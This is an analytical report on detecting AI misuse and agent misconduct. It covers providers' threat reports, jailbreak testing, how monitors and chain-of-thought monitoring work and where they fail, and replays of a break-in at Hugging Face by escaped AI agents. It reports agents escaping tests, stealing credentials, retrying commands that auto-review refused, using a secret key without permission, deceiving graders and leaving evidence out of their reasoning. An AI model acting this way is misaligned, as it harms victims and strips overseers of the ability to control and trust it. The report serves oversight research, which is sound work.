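A search that covers a share c of the relevant records with recall r finds, on average, a share c × r of the incidents. If a developer searches 90 percent of its records with 80 percent recall and finds four incidents, the best simple estimate of the total is 4 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 5.6. The real number could be higher, since incidents in forgotten test environments or falsified transcripts are likely to be harder to find.

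A developer that searches its logs only for escapes will miss agents that misbehave while using access they were given. Anthropic's first search looked for models that had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, so it would not have covered UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, in which internet access was allowed. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents on the German wiki also had permission to use the web, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face.

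A search can return the right transcript and still miss the incident if a monitor or human reviewer misjudges it. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the first three incidents and found that those designed to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. During earlier checks of its training environments, Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

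Developers also decide which findings are serious enough to publish. Anthropic's wide search found no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less serious ones. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, the company found that models had exploited various faults in their closed environments without compromising anything outside, and a count of break-ins leaves out such near misses.

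Incident collections compiled by outsiders inherit all these gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports and warns that companies may have failed to catch or disclose much more severe cases. Independent researchers can fill some of these gaps, but their first searches are incomplete too. According to Fortune, the group that documented the German wiki later found 12 more websites, with activity from before and after the period covered in its first report.

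The sources Anthropic names for its wide search are mainly its own tests and training, so the search offers little evidence about how customers were using Claude.

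## What AI providers detect when people misuse their services

Most public evidence about misuse by customers comes from threat reports written by AI providers. The providers choose which cases to describe, and can include only those they detected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the "most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse. Such reports are good evidence of how providers detect misuse, but not of how often they succeed.

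### From a flagged request to a ban

Detection often starts with a classifier that screens each request. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous, along with all related exchanges. Anthropic investigated further because the experiments were planned for a military research institute. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

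Other investigations start with a tip. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the same report through its own detection systems and investigations. The research project All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about the eighth, a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI, which had seen a repeat offender on its own platform, led Anthropic to the ninth, an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

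Published security research can also help providers detect misuse. OpenAI (2025) banned a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

Human investigators then look for related accounts and try to work out who is behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how investigators matched text and images from ChatGPT with posts on X, which helped them connect the accounts to a wider network. If they confirm misuse, the provider bans the accounts and may warn victims, other companies or the authorities. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for cyber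 misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

A ban halts one user's access, but the halt can be brief. After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic banned the platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, but the operator was back within days.

### Operations split into harmless-looking parts

Screening works best on openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

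Sometimes providers can't recognize misuse from any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. These invented people talked to at least 25,000 real users during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. An investigator had to know how the studio advertised the apps and that users were paying to send messages to recognize the fraud.

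Combining requests from one account can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, and in any week one in 100 scans a network, one in 100 tests a list of passwords and one in 100 exports a large database. Investigating every account that scans a network would mean checking 100,000 accounts. If the three activities are independent, only about ten accounts do all three. The real number would be much higher, because companies that test their clients' defences routinely do all three. Investigators would still have to distinguish these companies from attackers, but would have far fewer accounts to check.

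This method fails if the attacker uses a different account for each task and the provider can't connect them. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The opposite problem occurs when many people share an account. Anthropic found a reseller using one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the account's history mixed their work. One customer drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

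When an attacker uses a stolen access key, the account's owner appears responsible. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and mixed the malicious requests with the legitimate owners' requests. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. To detect this kind of misuse, the provider has to notice that a familiar customer's behavior has changed.

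Some operations also use several companies' models, so no provider sees all the requests. The dating-app studio used other providers' models to suggest replies and create profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who appeared to combine models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misuse is seldom confined to one platform. The chikungunya platform's developers built a system that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. If this worked, it would look to Anthropic like a drop in dangerous requests.

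Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case. Companies that see the attack from the victim's side can also help. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers were using hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malicious software. Anthropic had seen the same methods used by a suspected Russian espionage group that was building and running its tools with Claude.

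### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of a divided operation is a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins.

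The attackers built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. Requests came faster than human operators could have sent them. A smaller or slower campaign might therefore have gone unnoticed for longer.

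During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not give the dates of those notices. It told the public on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the activity and seven weeks after the investigation ended.

The detection delay is unknown because Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began. It acknowledges that the attackers avoided detection long enough to launch their operation, and that some of Claude's work continued across sessions over several days. The campaign had therefore probably been running for at least a few days when Anthropic noticed it, and possibly much longer.

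In Anthropic's examples of individual attacks, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. The operators' reviews added only minutes. Together, these two stages took about three to ten hours, though a full attack also involved other steps. Banning accounts during the investigation was therefore important, because a provider that waited ten days for it to finish would leave time for many more attacks.

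A reporting deadline may also expire before a provider knows everything that happened. If Anthropic had been required to report within 72 hours of noticing the campaign, the report would have been due a week before its ten-day investigation ended. The company could have sent a short notice by the deadline, but probably not a reliable list of victims.

Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's account. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organizations could look for in their own records. The attribution to China and the estimate of Claude's share of the work rest on Anthropic's own analysis. Anthropic says it shared information with industry partners and the authorities, but other organizations would have learned little from the public report about whether they had been targets. The company's September 2026 report includes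 technical traces for many of its cases.

Claude's transcripts contained some false claims of success, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a secret discovery. An investigator using transcripts alone could therefore overcount successful attacks, and would need telemetry from the victims to check the count.

### How long other operations lasted

Anthropic rarely says both when an operation began and when it was detected. But its September report covers only operations disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, so a reader can work out some limits on how long detection took.

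| Operation | Known dates | What they imply |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising company runs about 70 fake news sites | Sites set up in mid-2025; coordinated posting on September 11, 2025 | Ban came at least 11 weeks after the coordinated posting |
| Former Russian state-media editor spreads false claims about Moldova's president | Before the election of September 28, 2025 | Ban came at least nine weeks after the election |
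| Data thieves use a victim's stolen Claude key | About three weeks of use | Attackers had at least three weeks' access through that key |
| Russia-based team develops software for attack drones | Work began in mid-May 2026 | Ban came within about 15 weeks |

These intervals end at the ban, so they may include time Anthropic spent investigating. In the French case, the company says it detected signs of coordination on September 11, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. It's unclear whether its staff noticed this that day or found it later in old posts.

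In the Moldovan case, the ban came too late to affect the September vote, though it may have prevented later propaganda. In the French case, Anthropic says it acted before the network could build a genuine audience, but the sites had already published at least 8,913 articles. Most of these attracted little visible interest, so the limited harm may have been due more to weak content than to fast detection.

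Providers can sometimes intervene earlier than anyone else because they see an operation's preparations. A social media platform usually sees an influence campaign only once the posts are circulating. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and the company found no evidence that its later surveillance stages had been used on real people.

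Hacking leaves less time for detection. The data thieves in the table belonged to a loose group of criminals. In one attack, the group went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Detection within a day would have been too late for the victim of the three-hour attack, but it could have protected many of the 30 companies.

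### When a provider tells the police

AI providers don't always warn the authorities when they detect a dangerous user. The German broadcaster DW reported that an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the suspected shooter's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether to ban the user and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian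 shooter's chats* (2026) reported that the chats described gun violence and that staff had debated contacting Canadian law enforcement.

The failure came after detection. The monitor had raised an alert and people had read it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the port-sweep alert in June 2026. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision, because reviewers were already looking at the account. If OpenAI had called the police, they would have had eight months to act, but it is uncertain whether they could have prevented the shooting. The public accounts don't establish what they would have found or what they could legally have done.

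OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Once the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for finding returning banned users had missed. O'Leary doesn't say when that account was opened or what it contained, so we can't tell whether the account offered another chance to intervene.

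The case for a high threshold for referring users to the police is that most people who write about violence don't commit it. Every referral exposes someone's private conversations to the police, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send officers to the homes of novelists and people in distress who pose no threat to others. Police would also have more reports to sort through before reaching an urgent one.

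OpenAI's old threshold depended on how much a user chose to reveal, but someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the target, method and date. O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible to allow for this, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

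OpenAI began revising the criteria "several months" before the letter of February 26, so the work probably started before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old rules. Such a review could have brought the June account back to the company's attention. It would also have been a much smaller task than searching everyone's conversations, because the company already knew which accounts its reviewers had considered dangerous enough to ban.

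Referral rules for other kinds of misuse are less clear. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so outsiders cannot judge whether it followed its own threshold in a particular case.

### What providers miss

Nobody knows what share of misuse providers catch, so a rise in published cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

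Providers could roughly estimate their miss rate from operations that outsiders expose. If journalists and security companies uncovered ten operations that had used Claude, and Anthropic had already caught six of them, its miss rate for operations of that kind would be about 40 percent. Such a sample would favour misuse that leaves public traces, such as fake news sites, over private weapons research. Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report came from tips, but this is not enough for an estimate because the report does not list the operations outsiders found that Anthropic's own systems had already caught.

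Searching stored records for a particular group of users can also reveal misuse that classifiers missed. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Classifiers had largely allowed two toxin projects described elsewhere in Anthropic's report. The classifiers were designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds.

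This kind of search requires stored conversations. Some business customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. A provider may still be able to screen these requests as they arrive, but it can't search them later when it learns of a new threat. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. Anthropic learned about the platform partly because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners that did not retain data. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely.

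Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because a user can run them without sending anything to the developer. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system was designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished version ran on local models. Anthropic could ban the consultant and stop Claude from helping further with the software, but the ban had no effect on the system already in use. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, a weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation tools that worked offline.

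Stricter controls on hosted models may encourage more users to switch to local ones. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Yet the two China-linked influence operations it banned in 2026 had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. A provider can detect such users only while they consider its hosted model worth the risk. After they switch to a local model, discovery may depend on an outsider finding them by chance, as in Pham's case.

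## Tests of how well automated monitors detect misconduct

Measuring a monitor's recall requires sessions known to be bad, and measuring its false-positive rate requires sessions known to be harmless, preferably ones that resemble ordinary use. Few published tests have both. Many also rely on AI models to decide which sessions are bad. If the monitor and the labelling model share a blind spot, the monitor's mistakes there will be counted as correct.

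### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for a system designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally while it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes those numbers. If the probe's score is high enough, a small Claude model trained for the purpose also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

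The researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Nearly all the traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05 percent. A rate of 0.05 percent is half the rate assumed earlier for the imaginary developer's monitor and would mean about 500 flags per million requests.

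The system can block 500 answers without anyone reading them. But someone has to investigate to find an operation like the covert biology platform that Anthropic uncovered in May. Investigating 500 flags at 30 minutes each would take 250 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for the original version of the system. But when they tested a version of the older design themselves, it flagged only 0.073 percent of production traffic. By that comparison, the new system's main improvement is that it uses 3.5 percent as much computing power.

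Unlabelled live traffic can't show how much the system missed, so Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards. To count as successful, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. AI models wrote the marking criteria and graded the answers. The testers found one successful jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours.

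This result shows how hard it is to find a reliable jailbreak, but it doesn't measure recall. It also rests on a single success. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four successful jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none at that rate.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring recall. The researchers took about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers whose work had not gone into training the classifiers. They set the probe to flag 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot sessions. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded when the researchers combined it with the small classifier. But attacks that would have failed anyway count as successes for the defence, so the share of harmful answers it misses may be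 higher. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers.

An outside test of OpenAI's safeguards produced much less favourable figures. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model and its safeguards together refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of these requests that got through therefore fell by about half, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1 percent to 4.7 percent.

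At a false-positive rate of 4.7 percent, a million harmless requests would produce 47,000 false alerts, compared with at most about 500 at Anthropic's rate. The systems differ, but the choice of harmless requests probably explains much of the gap. A test of biology safeguards is likely to use harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, whereas most of Claude's live traffic has nothing to do with weapons. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless requests used to measure it.

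SecureBio's figures also combine outright blocks with answers that a jury of AI models judged to contain no real help. The two differ in their value for detection, because the developer gets no alert if a model declines a request and no system records the refusal as suspicious.

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor separately. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the answer is dangerous. The test set includes borderline cases from real traffic, invented examples and conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. The set is good for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to the share of misuse the monitor catches in live traffic, because the investigators can supply only conversations they already know about and the invented examples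 cover only the kinds of misuse their writers thought of.

### Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Each model redid the last turn of every task, while another model simulated its tools. OpenAI's monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service.

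The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063 percent of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135 percent). In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The level at which a monitor alerts staff greatly affects their workload. Checking Astra's 34 serious flags at half an hour each would take 17 hours. The monitor also gave Astra a level 1 or 2 flag on 13.62 percent of tasks, or about 7,400, and checking those would take another 3,700 hours. Many of these flags were for minor faults, such as overstating how well a task had gone. But an early sign of a serious incident may also look minor, as the first notes on the agents' message board did in May.

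Level 4 is for misconduct that appears to be part of a broader plan. OpenAI says the monitor has only given this rating by mistake or in artificial tests. Staff therefore have reason to doubt a level 4 alert, although a real one would be the most urgent they could get.

These figures count flags, so they don't measure recall or the false-positive rate. The 53 percent fall in serious flags could mean Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitor detects less of its misconduct. OpenAI judged misconduct by the models' written reasoning, and its other tests show Astra's reasoning reveals less. If both models misbehaved equally often, a drop in recall from 90 to 42 percent would also cut serious flags by 53 percent.

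Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI placed decoy systems beside some of its hardest hacking tasks and checked whether agents attacked them, a measure that doesn't depend on how openly the agents wrote about what they did. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how well a monitor can work out what a model has done. It uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, with some additions. Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. For example, the testers may add a hint to a problem and ask whether the hint affected Astra's answer, or they may ask whether Astra cheated on a coding task. A grader supplies the correct label.

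OpenAI summarizes the results in a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly clears. If r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

g-mean² = r(1 − f)

A monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 percent scores 0.891. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent raises the score only to 0.899, but for a developer with a million sessions a day, that cut would reduce false alerts from about 10,000 a day to about 1,000. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to whether staff could keep up with the alerts.

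The testers gave the monitor the reasoning, the actions or both. Monitors given the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions, and generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI found that actions alone would usually be enough to catch highly destructive behaviour. Actions are less useful for catching a model that deliberately does poor work, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an unintentional one.

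Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor was given only the reasoning. It also generally scored lower when the monitor was given everything, which is more worrying because OpenAI's live monitor works that way. Astra scored higher only when the monitor was given just the actions.

The main reason is that Astra writes less reasoning, often little or none, and leaves out evidence the monitor needs. Much of the gap disappears when both models write at length. Astra's wording can also be less revealing. In a set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe a workaround as bypassing a rule, while Astra often described the same kind as ordinary code organization.

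Some of the smaller differences reflect faults in the tests. OpenAI reviewed a test about asking users for consent and found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's lower scores in that test came from two missed cases. For tests of this type, OpenAI reports results based on as few as three examples of the behaviour.

### The declining reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring

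According to Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI warned in a mid-2025 paper that chain-of-thought monitoring, though valuable, was "fragile" and might not last. It works only if a model needs to write down its reasoning and does so honestly enough for a monitor to follow.

Astra has less need to write its reasoning down than GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI gave it competition maths problems and did not let it reason in writing before answering. Astra could solve about half the problems that take a person 31 minutes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If a model can plan misconduct without writing anything, a monitor can detect it only from the model's actions.

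Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow these harmless instructions may also be able to leave signs of misconduct out of its reasoning. In separate tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to try.

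OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It adds that the findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, but Astra also scored lower in tests where nobody asked it to hide anything. It also says that Astra is less likely to break security and safety rules, which is a reason to expect fewer incidents but doesn't help a monitor catch those that still happen.

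OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so misconduct that requires long planning may still leave a readable trace. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

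Outside organizations may have less information than OpenAI because they often see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. In UK AISI's long simulated hacking sessions, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing. The institute had intended to use summaries to monitor its own hacking tests. If the problem continues, it could have to rely mainly on the model's actions.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning, but is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by directly rewarding or punishing the content of the reasoning during training. If later models show a similar decline, OpenAI expects to soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many kinds of misconduct with its current monitors. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit, which it has not disclosed, unless it finds new ways to show that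 its models behave well.

### Replays of the July break-in

OpenAI also ran some of its monitoring systems on records of the Hugging Face incident. One was auto-review, an automatic check of agents' commands. If a command needs special permission, a second model examines it before it runs and can block it or ask the user. According to OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested.

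A replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around auto-review's refusal in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying a similar command. If the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack had behaved the same way, about 35 would have tried to get around it. Most of those attempts might also have failed, but the agents shared what they learned, so one success could have helped many of them.

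OpenAI also says its product classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk work in the hacking evaluation as unsafe. But the models were supposed to be hacking, so a classifier that flags attempts to exploit software would also flag agents that stayed within the test. Staff could not use those flags to identify which agents had escaped.

The company's strongest claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face's server first released internal data at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come by 04:38 on July 10. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for about 52 hours. If staff had responded as quickly as they did on July 19, they would have begun stopping the evaluation at least 18 hours before the first data release.

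This is useful evidence that the July transcripts contained enough information for an early warning. It is weaker evidence that a monitor without information about the incident would have detected the warning signs, because a known incident is easier to recognize than a new one. OpenAI says that its retrospective reviews became better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". It does not say the same of the live monitor, but it revised and expanded that monitor after the break-in, when it already knew what the agents had done.

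The claim also doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every session would have warned them at least as early. Suppose OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, 1,200 of which used the message board, and the monitor had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 28,800. Staff would have received 288 false pages from this evaluation alone. The false-positive rate could well be higher in a hacking test than in ordinary office use, because much of the authorized work in a hacking test looks like an attack.

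A replay also assumes that staff would have acted on the page, although they did not act on the June 27 alert.

OpenAI chose the incident, ran the replay and reported the result itself. Wijk and colleagues independently studied what the agents did, but their study doesn't verify how the new monitor would have performed. A more convincing replay would fix the monitor's settings in advance, then run it on incidents its designers had not seen and on a random sample of harmless sessions. An outsider could count the missed incidents and false alarms.

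Hindsight doesn't guarantee success, though. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 case even when the company tested them on it afterwards.

The July replay may also be a poor predictor of the monitor's performance on Astra. OpenAI said the models in that incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the test's grading system. The monitor would have less evidence of misconduct to detect if a model wrote little or described its actions in more neutral terms.

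### From test results to detection delay

The table shows what each test measured. A dash means that the test gives no such figure.

| Test | Data | Who labelled it | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Nobody | – | About 0.05% at most | 3.5% of the older system's computing |
| Anthropic's probe alone | About 7,000 saved attacks | AI models | 98.6% of attacks failed | 0.1% of WildChat | Close to zero |
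| SecureBio's test of Astra's safeguards | Biology requests | SecureBio, with AI models judging partial refusals | 82.9% | 4.7% | – |
| OpenAI's Codex simulation | 54,218 staff tasks | OpenAI's monitor | – | 0.063% of all tasks flagged as serious, rightly or wrongly | – |
| OpenAI's monitorability tests | Constructed tasks | Graders | Part of a combined score | Part of a combined score | – |
| Auto-review replay | Sessions from the July incident | OpenAI | "Most" dangerous actions | – | – |
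| Chain-of-thought monitor replay | The July incident | OpenAI | Page more than a day early | – | – |

Only the last test reports a detection time. The others measure whether a monitor recognizes misconduct, and how this affects detection delay depends on how often the misconduct recurs. If a monitor with recall r has an independent chance of catching each bad session, the first alert takes 1/r bad sessions on average. For an incident that produces a bad session every two hours, the average time to the first alert would be 2.2 hours with a recall of 0.9, four hours with a recall of 0.5, and 20 hours with a recall of 0.1.

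As with sampling, long and repetitive incidents like July's are the easiest to catch, and even a mediocre monitor could detect one in time for a halt. A monitor with a recall of 0.5 misses half of the incidents that consist of a single bad session, and those stay hidden until a victim complains or someone searches the logs.

A monitor may recognize misconduct too late. OpenAI's monitor for customers' use of Astra runs alongside the agent instead of making it wait for approval. It can pause a conversation automatically in some products, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur first. A test that has the monitor judge a complete transcript doesn't measure this delay.

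In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) use public documents to model a typical AI developer and identify the same problem. They compare a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act, and argue that a late signal can make an otherwise sound intervention ineffective. Their analysis contains no measured detection rates, but the July incident illustrates the effect of such a delay. Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after its server first released internal data. An alert 30 minutes after that release would have come too late to stop the agents sharing the credentials, but early enough to prevent most of what they did with them.

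Developers could measure the full delay by staging a harmless imitation of an incident in live systems, without warning on-call staff, and timing how long the staff take to stop it. OpenAI already uses artificial cases to check whether its monitor raises the right alert. An unannounced exercise would also test whether anyone reads the alert, understands it and has the authority to act.

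## What victims, cloud providers and governments can see from outside

### How long ordinary intrusions go unnoticed

If a developer's monitors miss an incident, its discovery depends on people outside the company. Ordinary cybersecurity offers some evidence of how long that can take. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins at other organizations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, meaning how long an intruder was present before being detected, of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 in 2024.

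Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of these cases. Outsiders alerted them in 34 percent, and the attackers did in the remaining 14 percent. The median dwell time was 25 days when an outsider alerted the victim and nine days when the victim found the evidence.

The sample contains only break-ins that someone discovered and considered serious enough to call in Mandiant. Leaving out undiscovered intrusions makes dwell times look shorter than they are, while leaving out minor ones that victims dealt with quickly on their own makes them look longer. The overall median also hides large differences between types of intrusion. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies, the median was 122 days.

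These figures mostly describe human intruders. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from human and systemic failures, and that Mandiant doesn't consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches.

An attack run by AI agents may be over long before a typical victim notices it. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's threat researchers in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. If Hugging Face had taken 14 days to notice the July break-in, it would have found it on July 25, 12 days after the agents' last recorded action.

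Human criminals have become faster too. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Dwell times for AI agents could be shorter or longer than those Mandiant reports. An agent that makes thousands of clumsy attempts gives its victim more chances to notice. But in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, and an agent that has escaped from a test has no reason to send a ransom note.

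An agent that misuses access it was given may be even harder to spot. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, two security executives recommend treating agents like insider threats and logging everything they do on a network. North Korean IT workers are such insiders, since they have valid accounts and real duties. Their figure of 122 days may be a better guide for an agent working inside a company than the overall figure of 14.

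### What a victim's records reveal

A victim that learns of a break-in late may no longer have the records to investigate it. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, but intrusions involving one stealthy type of malware lasted 393 days on average. Claude's January break-in became public in September, more than seven months later. A victim that kept its logs for 90 days would no longer have had any from the break-in when Anthropic contacted it.

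When the records exist, they may show that the intruder was an AI agent. Elastic, which sells security software, lists signs of this from the Hugging Face break-in. The agents repeated commands that had already worked, followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless ones, and took routes that no person would have chosen. They also left text about the test they were trying to pass.

Elastic recommends using these signs to interpret other alerts, not as alarms themselves. It prefers alerts about outcomes, such as a data-processing program that starts collecting passwords or contacting unfamiliar addresses. These alerts work whether the intruder is a person or an agent. They also help when the logs record an intruder's commands under the name of a legitimate service, as can happen after this kind of break-in.

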